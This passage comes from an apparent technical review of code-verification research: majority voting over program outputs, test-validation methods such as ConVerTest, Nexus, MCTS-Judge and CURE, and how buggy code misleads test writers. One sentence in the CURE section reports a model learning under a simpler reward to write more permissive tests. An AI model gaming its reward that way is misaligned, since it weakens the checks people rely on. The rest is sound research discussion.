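Combining the tests reduced false rejections by 9 to 16 percentage points but raised false acceptances by 5 to 7 points. Even with 100 sets, the verdict was wrong for more than a fifth of the correct programs. Independent mistakes should largely cancel out over so many tests, so shared mistakes probably account for part of the remaining error.

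CodeRM-8B was less accurate than Llama-3.1-70B with one set of tests but more accurate with 100 sets. The paper suggests that CodeRM-8B's tests may be more varied. Voting would help more when a test writer's mistakes vary than when it repeats the same mistake.

The gain from selection depended heavily on the benchmark. Selecting from 100 Llama-3-8B programs using 100 sets of tests raised the share of problems solved on HumanEval Plus from 53.6% for a random candidate to 72.0%. On LiveCodeBench, the share rose only from 12.0% to 15.2%.

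In CodeRM's experiments on HumanEval Plus, CodeT reached 65.3% with tests from Llama-3.1-70B, while counting passes on sets of tests from the same model reached 72.0%. This reverses the ranking in CodeT's own experiments. The two papers used different test formats and models, and CodeRM's test writer also saw a candidate program, so neither result shows that one rule is better in general.

### Voting on outputs alone

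A judge that supplies only inputs uses the majority output, the one that most candidates return, instead of predicting the output itself. If four of the six programs in the worked example were correct, the majority output for "bookkeeper" would be "e", and the judge's wrong prediction would do no harm.

When only two of the six programs are correct, the vote selects the wrong output on five of the eight inputs. All six programs agree on "aab", "hello" and "apple", but the four longest-run programs outvote the two correct ones on the rest. The judge has discarded its own expected outputs, seven of which were right and one wrong.

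Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *MAJORITY VOTING FOR CODE GENERATION*, study a version called Functional Majority Voting. It first drops every program that crashes or runs out of time on any input. It then compares each remaining program with all the others. If $o_{i,k}$ is the output of program $i$ on input $k$, the program's score over $K$ inputs is

$$S_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\,[\,o_{i,k}=o_{j,k}\,]$$

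where the bracket counts as 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they differ. In the example, each longest-run program matches three others on all eight inputs and the two correct programs on three, for a score of $3\times 8+2\times 3=30$. Each correct program scores $1\times 8+4\times 3=20$.

Unlike CodeT's grouping, the score gives partial credit. If two programs differ on one unusual input, their agreement on the other inputs still counts toward both scores.

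Launer and colleagues tested the method on LiveCodeBench, with 64 programs per problem from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model. On average, 30.8% of the programs were correct, while the program that won the vote was correct for 41.2% of the problems. At least one of the 64 programs was correct for 48.9% of the problems, so voting achieved a little over half of the possible gain. The inputs came from the benchmark itself so that their quality would not affect the comparison. A judge that has to write its own inputs may do worse.

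### Crashes and illegal inputs

Illegal inputs can remove correct programs from the vote. If the judge includes the empty word as an input, any rule that drops programs that crash will drop the correct `top_letter` program. This matters less with a benchmark's own inputs, which should be legal.

SemanticVote is an attempt to keep such programs in the vote. It treats the type of each crash as an output and groups programs whose outputs all match. It then returns the shortest program from the largest group that never crashed, or from the largest group overall if every program crashed at least once.

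*Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026) tested agreement among candidate programs with three Gemini models at three levels of reasoning effort, on HumanEval+ (164 problems) and MBPP+ (378 problems). Each of the 18 combinations of model, effort level and benchmark used 50 programs per problem, and the main runs used 50 model-written inputs. The best method that took crashes into account beat strict majority voting by 19 to 52 percentage points.

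That gap reflects the strict rule more than the value of voting. Strict voting drops every program that crashes and returns nothing if none is left. When at least one program survives, SemanticVote also chooses among the survivors in nearly the same way. Most of the gap must therefore come from problems where strict voting returned no program.

SemanticVote changed the share of problems solved by between −1.9 and +1.8 points compared with a much tougher baseline, taking the first program with valid syntax. It did better in seven of the 18 combinations, worse in seven and the same in four. There was little room for improvement because that baseline already solved 91% to 97% of the problems.

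How votes were counted also made little difference. Jiang and colleagues compared SemanticVote with MBR-Exec, which uses the same tally as Functional Majority Voting but treats crashes as outputs. The two never differed by more than 1.3 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

The inputs mattered more. Jiang and colleagues kept the same 100 programs per problem and changed only where the inputs came from. In the sketch method, the model first lists kinds of input, such as an empty list or a sorted list with repeats, and then writes several inputs of each kind. These are SemanticVote's results on HumanEval+ for three combinations of model and effort:

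| Source of inputs | Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | Gemini 3 Flash, medium | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches, then inputs | 99.3% | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Inputs written directly | 97.8% | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| Random values | 94.2% | 89.4% | 93.9% |
| Examples in the task | 95.0% | 86.6% | 90.9% |

Sketches did slightly better than inputs written directly, by two of 142 problems for Flash. Both did better than random values or the few examples in the task statement.

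Voting can't distinguish right programs from wrong ones when they all return the same outputs on the inputs used. This happens with all six programs in the worked example if the only inputs are "aab", "hello" and "apple". SemanticVote would then return the shortest program, which may well be one that omits part of the task.

### Searching for inputs that separate programs

Random inputs rarely expose the subtle bugs in competition programs. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a model to look for inputs on which two candidate programs return different outputs. The model reads the problem and both programs, runs experiments, and writes a small program that generates an input. The training reward is 1 if the outputs differ, 0 if they match, and −1 if the input is illegal or missing.

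The trained model supplies inputs for randomly chosen pairs of candidates and does not need to identify which candidate is right. All the candidates then vote on each input. Every program in the largest group gets one point, and the program with the most points across all inputs wins.

Ma and colleagues compared this method with several others on five sets of competition problems. The results below are for 64 candidates per problem from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, with 512 inputs or tests for each execution-based method:

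| Benchmark (problems) | Random candidate | CodeT | CodeRM | Vote, random inputs | Vote, trained inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO (307) | 62.8% | 69.8% | 68.4% | 70.2% | 74.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (175) | 66.2% | 70.5% | 71.4% | 70.4% | 73.7% |
| OJBench (232) | 28.9% | 32.1% | 31.3% | 34.1% | 34.9% |
| ICPC-Eval (118) | 16.6% | 21.3% | 18.5% | 22.2% | 25.8% |
| CodeForces (64) | 33.2% | 40.1% | 42.3% | 40.1% | 46.4% |

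The trained inputs gave the best result on every benchmark, both for this model and for a larger one. Voting with them beat a random candidate by 6.0 to 13.2 points and beat voting on random inputs, which is a fairer comparison, by 0.8 to 6.3 points. On the CodeForces set, 6.3 points is about four problems. Each method had the same number of inputs but not the same amount of computation, and the trained model may run code several times to find a single input.

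Voting on random inputs did about as well as CodeT, and sometimes better, even though it used no expected outputs. In 2022, Chen and colleagues had found CodeT clearly ahead, solving 65.8% of HumanEval problems with code-davinci-002, compared with 55.1% for grouping programs by their outputs alone. They explain that some programs returned nothing or zero whatever the input, and that these programs formed large groups. Most of these programs failed CodeT's tests. Newer models probably write fewer of them, which would make output voting safer.

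The trained model also found mistakes that official tests had missed. One problem asks for the highest score obtainable by repeatedly removing two neighbouring numbers from a row and adding the difference between them to the score. For the row 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, two candidates that had passed the benchmark returned 159 and 167. Removing 98 and 77, then 86 and 25, then 2 and 79 scores $21+61+77=159$, and no allowed order of removals scores more. The program that returned 167 had paired numbers that were never neighbours. The benchmark had marked this program as correct, so a method that selected it would have received credit for a wrong answer.

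### Voting to predict an expected output

Agreement can also turn an input alone into an ordinary test with an expected output. One way is to have a model write several programs for the task, run them all on that input and use the majority output as the expected one.

In *DUET*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) add votes from a model's step-by-step reasoning to votes from running code. The model writes ten programs, and DuET runs them on the input. Separately, the model writes ten outlines of an algorithm in ordinary language and works through each one to find the output. If these ten simulations disagree, DuET uses the model's direct predictions instead. A source whose ten votes are all the same counts double.

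The method assumes that the two sources tend to fail on different inputs. A running program does exactly what its code says, including any mistake in a loop. A step-by-step simulation isn't affected by coding mistakes, but the model can lose track of a long calculation.

Han and colleagues measured how often each method predicted the right output on 442 LiveCodeBench problems, using GPT-4 Turbo:

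| Method | Right outputs |
|---|---|
| One direct prediction | 65.8% |
| Vote over ten direct predictions | 74.2% |
| Vote over ten program runs | 75.5% |
| DuET | 81.1% |

DuET's advertised gain of 13.6 points is over a leaderboard result that used no voting. It gained 5.6 and 6.9 points over the two methods that also voted. DuET had more votes than either, but the extra votes alone don't explain the improvement. Combining simulations of outlines with simulations of code reached only 73.6%, so running real programs mattered.

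On a smaller set of 76 problems, Han and colleagues reported results separately for correct and incorrect generated code. When the code was correct, running it always gave the right output, and DuET gave the right output 97.3% of the time. When the code was wrong, running it gave the right output in 39.4% of cases, simulating the outline in 53.9% and DuET in 51.1%. Compared with running the code, DuET was therefore slightly less accurate when the code was correct, but its gain when the code was wrong was larger.

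Better predictions did not always lead to better choices of program. Han and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to write 20 candidates for each of 554 easy LiveCodeBench problems and chose between them using five tests:

| Expected outputs from | Correct program chosen |
|---|---|
| No tests | 33.9% |
| Direct predictions | 54.2% |
| Program runs | 48.6% |
| Simulations | 55.9% |
| DuET | 57.4% |

Program runs did worse here than direct predictions, although they had predicted outputs more accurately for the same model. Han and colleagues suggest that expected outputs chosen by a vote among a pool of programs are a poor way to rank that same pool. If nearly all the programs are correct, nearly all pass and the tests add little information. If most share a mistake, the tests favor programs that make it.

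Simulations come from a different process, but if the model misreads the task, its outlines and its programs can still share the mistake. Han and colleagues argue that writing several outlines makes a shared failure unlikely, but they don't measure how often the simulations and the programs agree on a wrong output.

### Why a majority can be wrong

The simplest model of a vote shows why the number of candidates can help or hurt. Suppose each candidate is independently correct with the same probability, and all the wrong candidates return the same output. The chance that the majority output is right is then:

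| Chance that a candidate is correct | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 15 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 74% | 79% | 91% |
| One third | 26% | 21% | 9% |

A vote among a few candidates is unreliable even when candidates are usually correct. When most candidates are wrong in the same way, adding more makes the vote more likely to choose the wrong answer.

Wrong programs are less likely to outvote correct ones if their outputs differ. If 19 of 64 programs are correct, the correct output still wins as long as no wrong output gets 19 or more votes. On yes-or-no tasks, there is only one possible wrong output, so the wrong votes can't be split.

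More candidates don't always help in practice either. When Ma and colleagues increased the number of candidates on ICPC-Eval from 8 to 64, the result with trained inputs rose from 23.1% to 25.8%, but the result with CodeRM's tests fell from 21.3% to 18.5%. A larger pool contains more correct programs but also more wrong ones that weak tests cannot reject.

Errors in samples from one model are unlikely to be fully independent. Jiang and colleagues recorded 119 cases in which SemanticVote chose a wrong program although a correct one was available. These cases came from only 52 problems, 34 of which led to an error in at least two of the 18 combinations. All three models belong to the Gemini family, so the study doesn't show whether candidates from different developers' models would have avoided those errors.

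A narrow majority gives some warning that the vote may be wrong. In the problems where SemanticVote failed, the largest group contained about 26 of the 50 programs on average, compared with 38 to 48 typically. A judge could look further when the majority is narrow, though the programs in a large group may still be based on the same misreading.

On 88 of the 119 problems that voting got wrong, the single program that the model wrote with randomness turned off was correct. This count leaves out the problems that voting got right, so it doesn't show that the single program is a better choice in general.

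Using agreement as a training signal can reinforce shared mistakes. Launer and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct without an answer key, giving a program a reward of 1 if its outputs matched the consensus on every input and 0 otherwise. When the consensus is wrong, a correct program gets 0, so the model is trained on a false rejection.

When they trained on half of the LiveCodeBench problems, the average program on the other half improved from 31.6% correct to about 34.5%. The standard errors are around three points, so this gain could be due to chance. They also trained and tested on the full benchmark in four settings:

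| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average program correct | 30.8% | 34.4% to 36.9% |
| Winner of the vote correct | 41.2% | 38.9% to 40.5% |
| At least one of 64 correct | 48.9% | 44.2% to 46.6% |

A typical program improved after training, but the model solved fewer problems when given 64 attempts. Launer and colleagues conclude that training mostly gave each attempt the benefit of voting. They attribute the lack of further progress to frequent agreement on wrong solutions, but do not report how often this happened. The two declines are within the margin of error, although they appeared in all four settings.

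Tasks with several right answers cause a different kind of failure. Suppose the task is to return the most frequent letter in "abababcc". Both "a" and "b" are correct, since each occurs three times. If three correct programs return "a", another three return "b", and four programs that wrongly look for the longest run return "c", the most common output is "c", even though six of the ten programs are correct. An output checker that accepts either right answer would solve the problem, but someone has to write it correctly.

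Searching for disagreement makes this worse, because an input on which two correct programs return different permissible answers looks just like one that exposes a bug. Partly for this reason, Ma and colleagues discarded inputs on which too many accepted solutions disagreed when they built their training data. But their voting rule compares outputs exactly, so correct programs that return different permissible answers would still split the vote.

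### Choosing a program is not the same as explaining a failure

Suppose a candidate returns "e" for "bookkeeper" but the judge expected "o". If most candidates return "e", that suggests the test is wrong, and if most return "o", that suggests this candidate is wrong. The judge could use this to decide which to repair, or to drop the test before it affects a score.

The studies of CodeT, Functional Majority Voting, SemanticVote and trained inputs don't report how often that inference is right. They mainly measure whether the selected program passes the benchmark's tests, and those results can be good even when many of the judgments about tests are wrong. In the worked example, selecting by pass count picks a correct program but still counts the "bookkeeper" failure against it. Conversely, a vote may correctly identify "e" as the answer but select a program with a bug that none of the inputs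 exposed.

CodeRM's false rejection rates come closer, but they describe verdicts on programs and don't show what share of the failed tests had a wrong expected output, an illegal input or a broken harness. To measure that, researchers would need to collect individual failures, find the cause of each with a trusted solution, and compare it with the cause inferred from the vote.

DuET's accuracy at predicting outputs can be used to estimate roughly what share of failing programs are correct. The estimate uses the easy task from the probability models, where 90% of candidates are correct, and changes only the accuracy of the tests. If 74.2% of expected outputs are right, as with the vote over direct predictions, the formula gives a share of about 79%. With DuET's 81.1%, the share falls only to about 74%.

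## Experiments that check tests before they count

Even with DuET's better predictions, nearly one in five expected outputs was wrong. Test validation is meant to catch these errors before they affect a score.

### What goes wrong in an invalid test

For *Nexus*, GPT-4.1-nano wrote tests from the task descriptions in seven benchmarks, and the researchers checked by hand whether the error in each wrong test was in its input or its expected output. On the six benchmarks where they report both shares, the error was in the expected output for 80% to 91% of the wrong tests. They don't say how many tests they examined, and neither category covers a broken test harness.

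In *Consistency Meets Verification*, Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026) examined a random sample of 100 invalid tests for two sets of Python problems. Two graduate students independently named the cause of each error. They agreed on 79% of the causes, and a third student settled the rest.

| Cause | Tests out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Expects behaviour that the task never requested | 28 |
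| Calls a library or function wrongly | 19 |
| Misunderstands the described logic | 15 |
| Misreads an edge case | 12 |
| Task description is ambiguous or incomplete | 12 |
| Input breaks a stated limit | 7 |
| Output has the wrong format | 7 |

In one example of the most common cause, a test requires a function to sort a list in place when the description only asks for a sorted list. For `top_letter`, such a test might require a capital letter.

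The first, third and fourth causes account for 55 of the 100 tests. In all three, the model got the task itself wrong, so redoing the arithmetic would not catch these mistakes.

### Cross-checking tests against programs

ConVerTest, the system that Taherkhani and colleagues built, has no reference solution. It uses one model to write both tests and programs, and then checks them against each other:

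1. The model writes a set of test stubs, each with an input and a function call but no expected output.
2. It completes each stub several times, and ConVerTest keeps the most frequent completion. Completions that differ only in formatting or variable names count as the same.
3. Separately, the model writes a program, asks itself questions about possible faults, answers them and revises the program. It repeats this to produce several programs.
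4. ConVerTest runs every program on every test and selects one program by CodeT's square-root rule.
5. It keeps the tests that the selected program passes and drops the rest.

Suppose the model wrote "o" as the expected output for "bookkeeper". If the selected program is correct, it returns "e", so ConVerTest drops the test. If the selected program instead looks for the longest run, it also returns "o", so the wrong test stays.

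Taherkhani and colleagues tried this with three models on BigCodeBench-Hard and on LBPP, a set of 161 hand-written problems. They counted a test as valid if it ran without error on the benchmark's own solution. The table gives the percentage of valid tests at each stage:

| Test writer | Benchmark | Test written in one step | Stub first, then output | Most frequent completion | After the cross-check |
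|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (12B) | BigCodeBench-Hard | 35 | 45 | 51 | 90 |
| Gemma (12B) | LBPP | 38 | 45 | 53 | 84 |
| Qwen3-Coder | BigCodeBench-Hard | 62 | 70 | 76 | 91 |
| Qwen3-Coder | LBPP | 54 | 60 | 73 | 88 |
| GPT-5-mini | BigCodeBench-Hard | 61 | 68 | 72 | 86 |
| GPT-5-mini | LBPP | 70 | 74 | 77 | 84 |

Separating the input from the output added 4 to 10 percentage points, and taking the most frequent completion added another 3 to 13. The cross-check helped Gemma far more than the other two models.

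These percentages don't show how many tests the cross-check removed. Taherkhani and colleagues also report the share of valid tests that survived, from which one can work out roughly what happened to every 100 tests:

| Test writer | Benchmark | Valid tests kept | Valid tests lost | Invalid tests removed | Invalid tests left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (12B) | BigCodeBench-Hard | 46 | 5 | 44 | 5 |
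| Gemma (12B) | LBPP | 47 | 6 | 38 | 9 |
| Qwen3-Coder | BigCodeBench-Hard | 69 | 7 | 17 | 7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | LBPP | 68 | 5 | 18 | 9 |
| GPT-5-mini | BigCodeBench-Hard | 68 | 4 | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5-mini | LBPP | 74 | 3 | 9 | 14 |

The cross-check removed about 90% of Gemma's invalid tests on BigCodeBench-Hard but only about 39% of GPT-5-mini's on LBPP. A stronger model makes fewer careless mistakes, so a larger share of its errors may be misreadings that its programs repeat. Taherkhani and colleagues acknowledge that wrong programs and wrong tests can agree, but they don't measure how often they do.

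The loss of valid tests looks small, at 4% to 11%. Line coverage (the share of the program's lines that the tests execute) and mutation score (the share of small artificial faults that the tests catch) each fell by at most two points.

ConVerTest drops a valid test only when the selected program fails it, which usually means the test has exposed a bug in that program. The filter therefore tends to discard the tests that catch the model's own mistakes. A mutation score may miss this loss, because artificial faults can differ a great deal from the mistakes models make. Running the dropped tests on incorrect programs that models actually wrote would measure the loss better.

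Better programs reduce the loss of valid tests. When Taherkhani and colleagues left out the self-questioning step, which improves the programs, the share of valid tests that survived fell by 2 to 12 points, with the largest drop for Qwen3-Coder on LBPP. The validity of the remaining tests hardly changed, so improving the programs did little to remove more bad tests.

### Debating an output, then running code

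Nexus repairs tests instead of dropping them. It starts with a fixed input and a quick guess at the expected output. Four copies of a model then review the guess, each with different instructions:

- The specification expert compares it with the stated requirements.
- The edge-case specialist looks at unusual inputs.
- The functional validator checks general properties, such as whether a sorted list still contains the original items.
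- The algorithmic analyst works through a likely algorithm step by step.

Another copy of the model, the curator, reads the reviews and decides on one expected output. The model then writes a program for the task, and Nexus runs the test on it. If the test fails, Nexus gives the model the program and the error message, and the model proposes a new expected output. This can happen up to five times.

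The researchers measured how often the final output matched the benchmark's own solution, using 20 inputs per task. These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini on five of the seven benchmarks:

| Method | HumanEval | HumanEval-Pro | TestEval | LiveCodeBench | ULT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 80.2% | 61.5% | 55.2% | 45.6% | 19.5% |
| Running code only | 85.2% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 54.1% | 21.2% |
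| Debate only | 91.7% | 76.0% | 59.1% | 45.4% | 21.8% |
| Both | 93.7% | 79.5% | 80.9% | 56.7% | 23.2% |

Debate helped most on HumanEval and its harder variant, while running code helped most on TestEval and LiveCodeBench. Outputs for the last two benchmarks may require longer calculations, which are more reliable when done by running code than by debate. Neither method helped much on ULT, a benchmark of functions from real software, where more than three quarters of the outputs were still wrong.

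The share of tasks with all 20 outputs right rose from 27% to 66% on HumanEval and from 5% to 17% on LiveCodeBench. If errors were independent, 93.7% accuracy would make only about 27% of the HumanEval suites valid rather than 66%, so the remaining errors are concentrated in certain tasks, as in the audits.

Nexus keeps every input, so it doesn't lose tests the way ConVerTest does, but it can damage them. The repair prompt tells the model to fix the failed assertions and to consider the output type and format that the program uses. It doesn't tell the model to check whether the program is wrong, although the researchers say elsewhere that the program may be imperfect. If the program looks for the longest run, the correct test `"banana" → "a"` fails, and the model may change the expected output to "b".

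The repairs improved accuracy overall, and most of the gain came in the first round. On TestEval, accuracy rose from 59.1% to 78.7% after one round and to 80.9% after five. On HumanEval, it fell from 93.3% after one round to 93.1% after three, which suggests that some repairs replaced right outputs with wrong ones. The researchers report only the net change, so the number of right outputs that Nexus made wrong is unknown.

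The Nexus experiments also used the tests as feedback for repairing buggy programs. On HumanEval, GPT-4.1-mini repaired 69% of the programs in one attempt when given tests from Nexus, and 28% when given tests with directly predicted outputs. This was by far the largest gain on any benchmark. On LiveCodeBench, the share rose only from 16% to 19%.

### Asking the same question five times

ConVerTest and Nexus both rely on programs that may be wrong. *MCTS-Judge* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) checks tests without any program. Before the judge sees a candidate, GPT-4o writes test cases from the problem statement. GPT-4o then checks five times whether each test case's expected output is right, and the judge keeps a test only if it consistently passes this check.

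GPT-4o gets the proposed answer each time, so it reviews one answer five times rather than making five separate attempts to find it. A model given "o" alongside "bookkeeper" may accept it more readily than a model working out the answer from scratch.

The value of repetition depends on how independent the reviews are. Suppose one review passes 95% of right tests and 30% of wrong ones. If 90 of 100 tests are right, the two extremes look like this:

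| | Right tests kept | Right tests lost | Wrong tests kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent reviews | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| Five identical reviews | 86 | 4 | 3 |

If the reviews are independent, the filter removes almost every wrong test but also discards more than a fifth of the right ones. The last four reviews add nothing if all the reviews are identical. Real reviews by one model probably fall between these two cases, and the right tests they discard are likely to be the difficult ones.

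Wang and colleagues don't report how many tests their filter dropped, how many of those were right, or how well the judge works without it. Their results are for the whole system, which also examines the code from several angles and searches for the most convincing line of analysis. On 100 competition problems, the system raised a small DeepSeek model's verdict accuracy from 41% to 80%. GPT-4o scored 55% when it judged the same problems by test cases alone, though it generated those tests with a different prompt.

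The judge predicts what the candidate program would return on three randomly chosen tests, and the system never runs the program. For each test, the judge works through the code line by line seven times, with the expected output hidden. The candidate passes the test if the majority prediction matches the expected output. A correct program can therefore fail a correct test because the judge simulated the program badly.

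The instructions for writing tests tell GPT-4o to avoid very large computations and extreme edge cases that the task doesn't require. This makes outputs easier to predict and programs easier to simulate, but it also makes the tests less likely to include inputs that often expose bugs.

### Training the test writer

Another approach is to train the test writer to produce fewer bad tests. CURE trains one model to write both programs and tests. It derives a reward for each test from the lead in the probability models, which is the margin by which correct programs pass more tests than wrong ones.

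During training, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem. The training data comes with trusted tests, which show which of the programs are correct. The reward for a generated test then follows two rules:

- If every correct program passes the test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
- If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

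With two correct `top_letter` programs and four that look for the longest run, the rewards are:

| Test | Correct programs | Longest-run programs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "banana" → "a" | both pass | all fail | +4 |
| "aab" → "a" | both pass | all pass | 0 |
| "bookkeeper" → "o" (wrong) | both fail | all pass | −4 |
| "bookkeeper" → "b" (wrong) | both fail | all fail | 0 |

The last test is wrong, but it can't change which program passes the most tests. The reward suits a judge that ranks candidates better than one that requires them to pass every test, since the stricter judge would reject both correct programs.

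Wang and colleagues tried a simpler reward that gives 1 to any test that all the correct programs pass, and found that the model learned to write more permissive tests. With this reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of wrong ones, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% under CURE's reward.

Training greatly improved the tests of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table also shows how often the model selected a correct program from 16 candidates using 16 tests:

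| Benchmark | Right tests: before | After | Correct program selected: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 27.8% | 73.3% | 51.7% | 60.2% |
| MBPP | 72.8% | 91.6% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.7% | 81.4% | 45.1% | 50.5% |
| CodeContests | 43.8% | 86.0% | 33.4% | 44.4% |
| CodeForces | 20.7% | 82.3% | 12.5% | 25.9% |

On CodeForces, test accuracy quadrupled, but the success rate of selection only doubled. A correct test may still be too easy to expose a wrong program, and no test can help select a correct program if all 16 are wrong.

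The trained model also wrote better candidates, so the selection results don't isolate the effect of the tests. A cleaner comparison used GPT-4o-mini to write the candidates and changed only the source of the tests. Selecting with tests from a smaller CURE-trained model found a correct program 5.5 percentage points more often, on average, than selecting with GPT-4o-mini's own tests. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote the candidates, the gain was 1.8 points.

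CURE discards no tests when the judge uses it, so the wrong ones still count. For the 14-billion-parameter model, between 8% and 27% of tests are wrong. CURE also needs trusted tests during training, though it doesn't need reference programs.

### Why the tests should come first

All four methods can work from the task description without the candidate. Many judges see the candidate before they write their tests, but two studies suggest that this is a mistake.

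Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, gave 11 models the same tasks with different material in the prompt. The tasks came from HumanEval (85), MBPP (213) and APPS (172), and the researchers kept only tasks that at least one model had solved wrongly. They then ran the generated tests on the benchmark's correct solution. The table gives the average percentage of tests that passed:

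| Material in the prompt | HumanEval | MBPP | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 78.3 | 71.9 | 67.1 |
| Description and correct code | 80.4 | 75.4 | 66.0 |
| Description and buggy code | 57.1 | 46.3 | 37.9 |
| Correct code only | 64.1 | 67.5 | 55.3 |
| Buggy code only | 57.2 | 46.1 | 37.6 |

Giving the models buggy code lowered their accuracy by 21 to 29 percentage points, while correct code raised it by at most 3.5. With buggy code, the description made almost no difference to their accuracy, even though it stated what the program should do.

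A judge doesn't know beforehand whether the candidate code is correct. On these figures, showing the judge the code would make its tests more accurate on average only if more than about 91% of the candidates were correct on HumanEval, or 88% on MBPP. On APPS it would never help. The thresholds would differ for other models and tasks, but a judge is usually needed because many candidates are wrong.

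The effect varied between models. On HumanEval, buggy code lowered the accuracy of Llama 3's tests from 68.5% to 26.9% and that of GPT-4's from 82.3% to 76.2%. All 11 models are now old, and newer ones may be less easily misled by buggy code. Huang and colleagues also found that models were less easily misled by code they had written themselves, but this is little help to a judge that grades other models' programs.

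A test that fails on correct code is wrong, but the bug in the prompt may not have caused the error. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, therefore call a test misguided only if it passes on the buggy program and fails on the corrected one. They criticise another measure in the earlier study, which counted every test that passed on the buggy program as misguided. Most such tests also pass on the corrected program, because a bug usually affects only some inputs.

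Zhao and colleagues used 318 Java methods with real bugs, each with a corrected version, and 11 more recent models. One method is supposed to report whether two pieces of text have the same contents, even if Java stores them as different types of object. The buggy version returns false when the types differ. A model given this version wrote a test that required the method to return false for two objects that both contained "abc".

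Buggy code increased the number of misguided tests and reduced the number that exposed the bug. Zhao and colleagues then had the models write a description of what each method was meant to do, and generated tests from the description alone. This produced fewer misguided tests and caught more bugs. Adding the description while leaving the code in the prompt was not enough, which fits the earlier finding that a description did nothing to offset the effect of buggy code.

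A judge normally has a task statement, so it doesn't need to reconstruct one from the code, but it must know how to call the program. Otherwise its tests may fail on import, like those in Usami and colleagues' audit. Giving the judge the function's name, its parameters and the file name would avoid this without revealing how the candidate works.

### Fixing the tests in advance

Writing the tests first protects them only if the judge can't quietly change them later. If the judge sees that a candidate returns "o" for "bookkeeper" and then changes the expected output from "e" to "o", the candidate has influenced the test. A simple precaution is to store the tests before opening any candidate and to record the reason for every later change.

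The judge could also quote the sentence in the task that justifies each assertion. For the "mississippi" test that requires "i", it would have to quote the rule that any letter with the highest count is acceptable, which would show that "s" is acceptable too. This should help most with invented requirements, the largest group in Taherkhani and colleagues' sample. It wouldn't prevent counting errors, because the judge could quote the right rule and still miscount the letters in "bookkeeper" and get "o".

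The specification expert in Nexus similarly compares each output with the stated requirements. Removing this expert lowered accuracy by 6.0 points on HumanEval-Pro and by 1.2 to 2.1 points on the other benchmarks. These effects are modest, but the other three reviewers could still catch some of the same mistakes.

Another check before scoring begins is to run the tests on control programs, whose correct verdicts are known in advance. For `top_letter`, one control could count the letters correctly and another could always return the first letter. If the suite rejects the first control, a test is wrong or the harness is broken. If it accepts the second, the suite is too weak. Even one correct control might have exposed some of the faulty checkers in *VerifierBench*.

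A correct control is a small reference solution, so it has the same limits. Even a control that shares the judge's misreading would reveal a missing import or a misspelled function name.

### When every candidate fails the same test

The main objection to filtering tests by how programs perform on them concerns tests that no candidate passes. Suppose six candidates are supposed to return the most common letter in a word, and all fail a test. They may all be correct, with the judge wrongly expecting "o" for "bookkeeper". Or they may all look for the longest run of a letter instead, with the judge rightly expecting "a" for "banana". Both cases produce six failures, but the second test may be the only one that reveals the shared bug.

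The methods treat such a test differently:

| Method | What happens to the test |
|---|---|
| ConVerTest | It drops the test, because the selected program fails it |
| Nexus | It tries to rewrite the expected output until its own program passes |
| MCTS-Judge | It keeps the test if the five reviews approve it |
| Counting passes with a CURE-trained test writer | It keeps the test, which has no effect on the ranking |

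The chance that the test is right depends on how often all the candidates share a bug. Imagine 1,000 tasks with one test each. At least one candidate is correct on 800 of them, and every candidate has the same bug on the other 200. Suppose 90% of the tests are right, a right test exposes the shared bug half the time, and no program matches a wrong expected output.

All the candidates then fail the 100 wrong tests, plus 90 right tests on tasks where they share a bug. So 90 of the 190 tests that no candidate passes, or 47%, are right. If candidates shared a bug on only 20 of the 1,000 tasks, 9 of 109 such tests would be right, or about 8%. Dropping these tests is therefore fairly safe on easy tasks but dangerous on hard ones.

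A correct test is more likely to be mistaken for a wrong one when the task is hard. In the experiments on Functional Majority Voting, about half of the LiveCodeBench problems had no correct program among 64. Those programs didn't necessarily share one bug, but any correct test that all of them failed would have looked wrong.

The cost of each response also depends on what the judge has to decide. In the example with 200 shared bugs, suppose the judge accepts a program only if it passes its test. These are the outcomes on the 190 tasks where every candidate fails:

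| What the judge does with the tests | Tasks where it rejects a correct program | Tasks where it accepts only wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps them all | 80 | 0 |
| Deletes them all | 0 | 110 |
| Checks each one and is right 90% of the time | 8 | 27 |

Deletion rescues correct programs on 80 tasks but lets wrong ones through on 110. Twenty of those 110 tasks had a wrong test that happened to reject wrong programs. If there were only 20 shared bugs, deletion would rescue correct programs on 98 tasks and let wrong ones through on 11, which many users would consider a good trade.

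Reducing the weight of a disputed test doesn't show whether the code or the test is wrong. Suppose a program passes nine tests and fails only the disputed one. It scores 90% if that test counts fully, about 95% if it counts half, and 100% if the judge deletes it. A correct program that fails a wrong test gets the same score as a wrong program that fails a right one, so any pass mark accepts both or rejects both. Unlike deleting the test, lowering its weight keeps the score below 100%, which signals that something is unresolved.

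If a judge only ranks candidates, none of these choices changes the winner, because every candidate loses the same amount. But all the candidates, including the winner, may be wrong, and deleting the test removes the warning that they might be.

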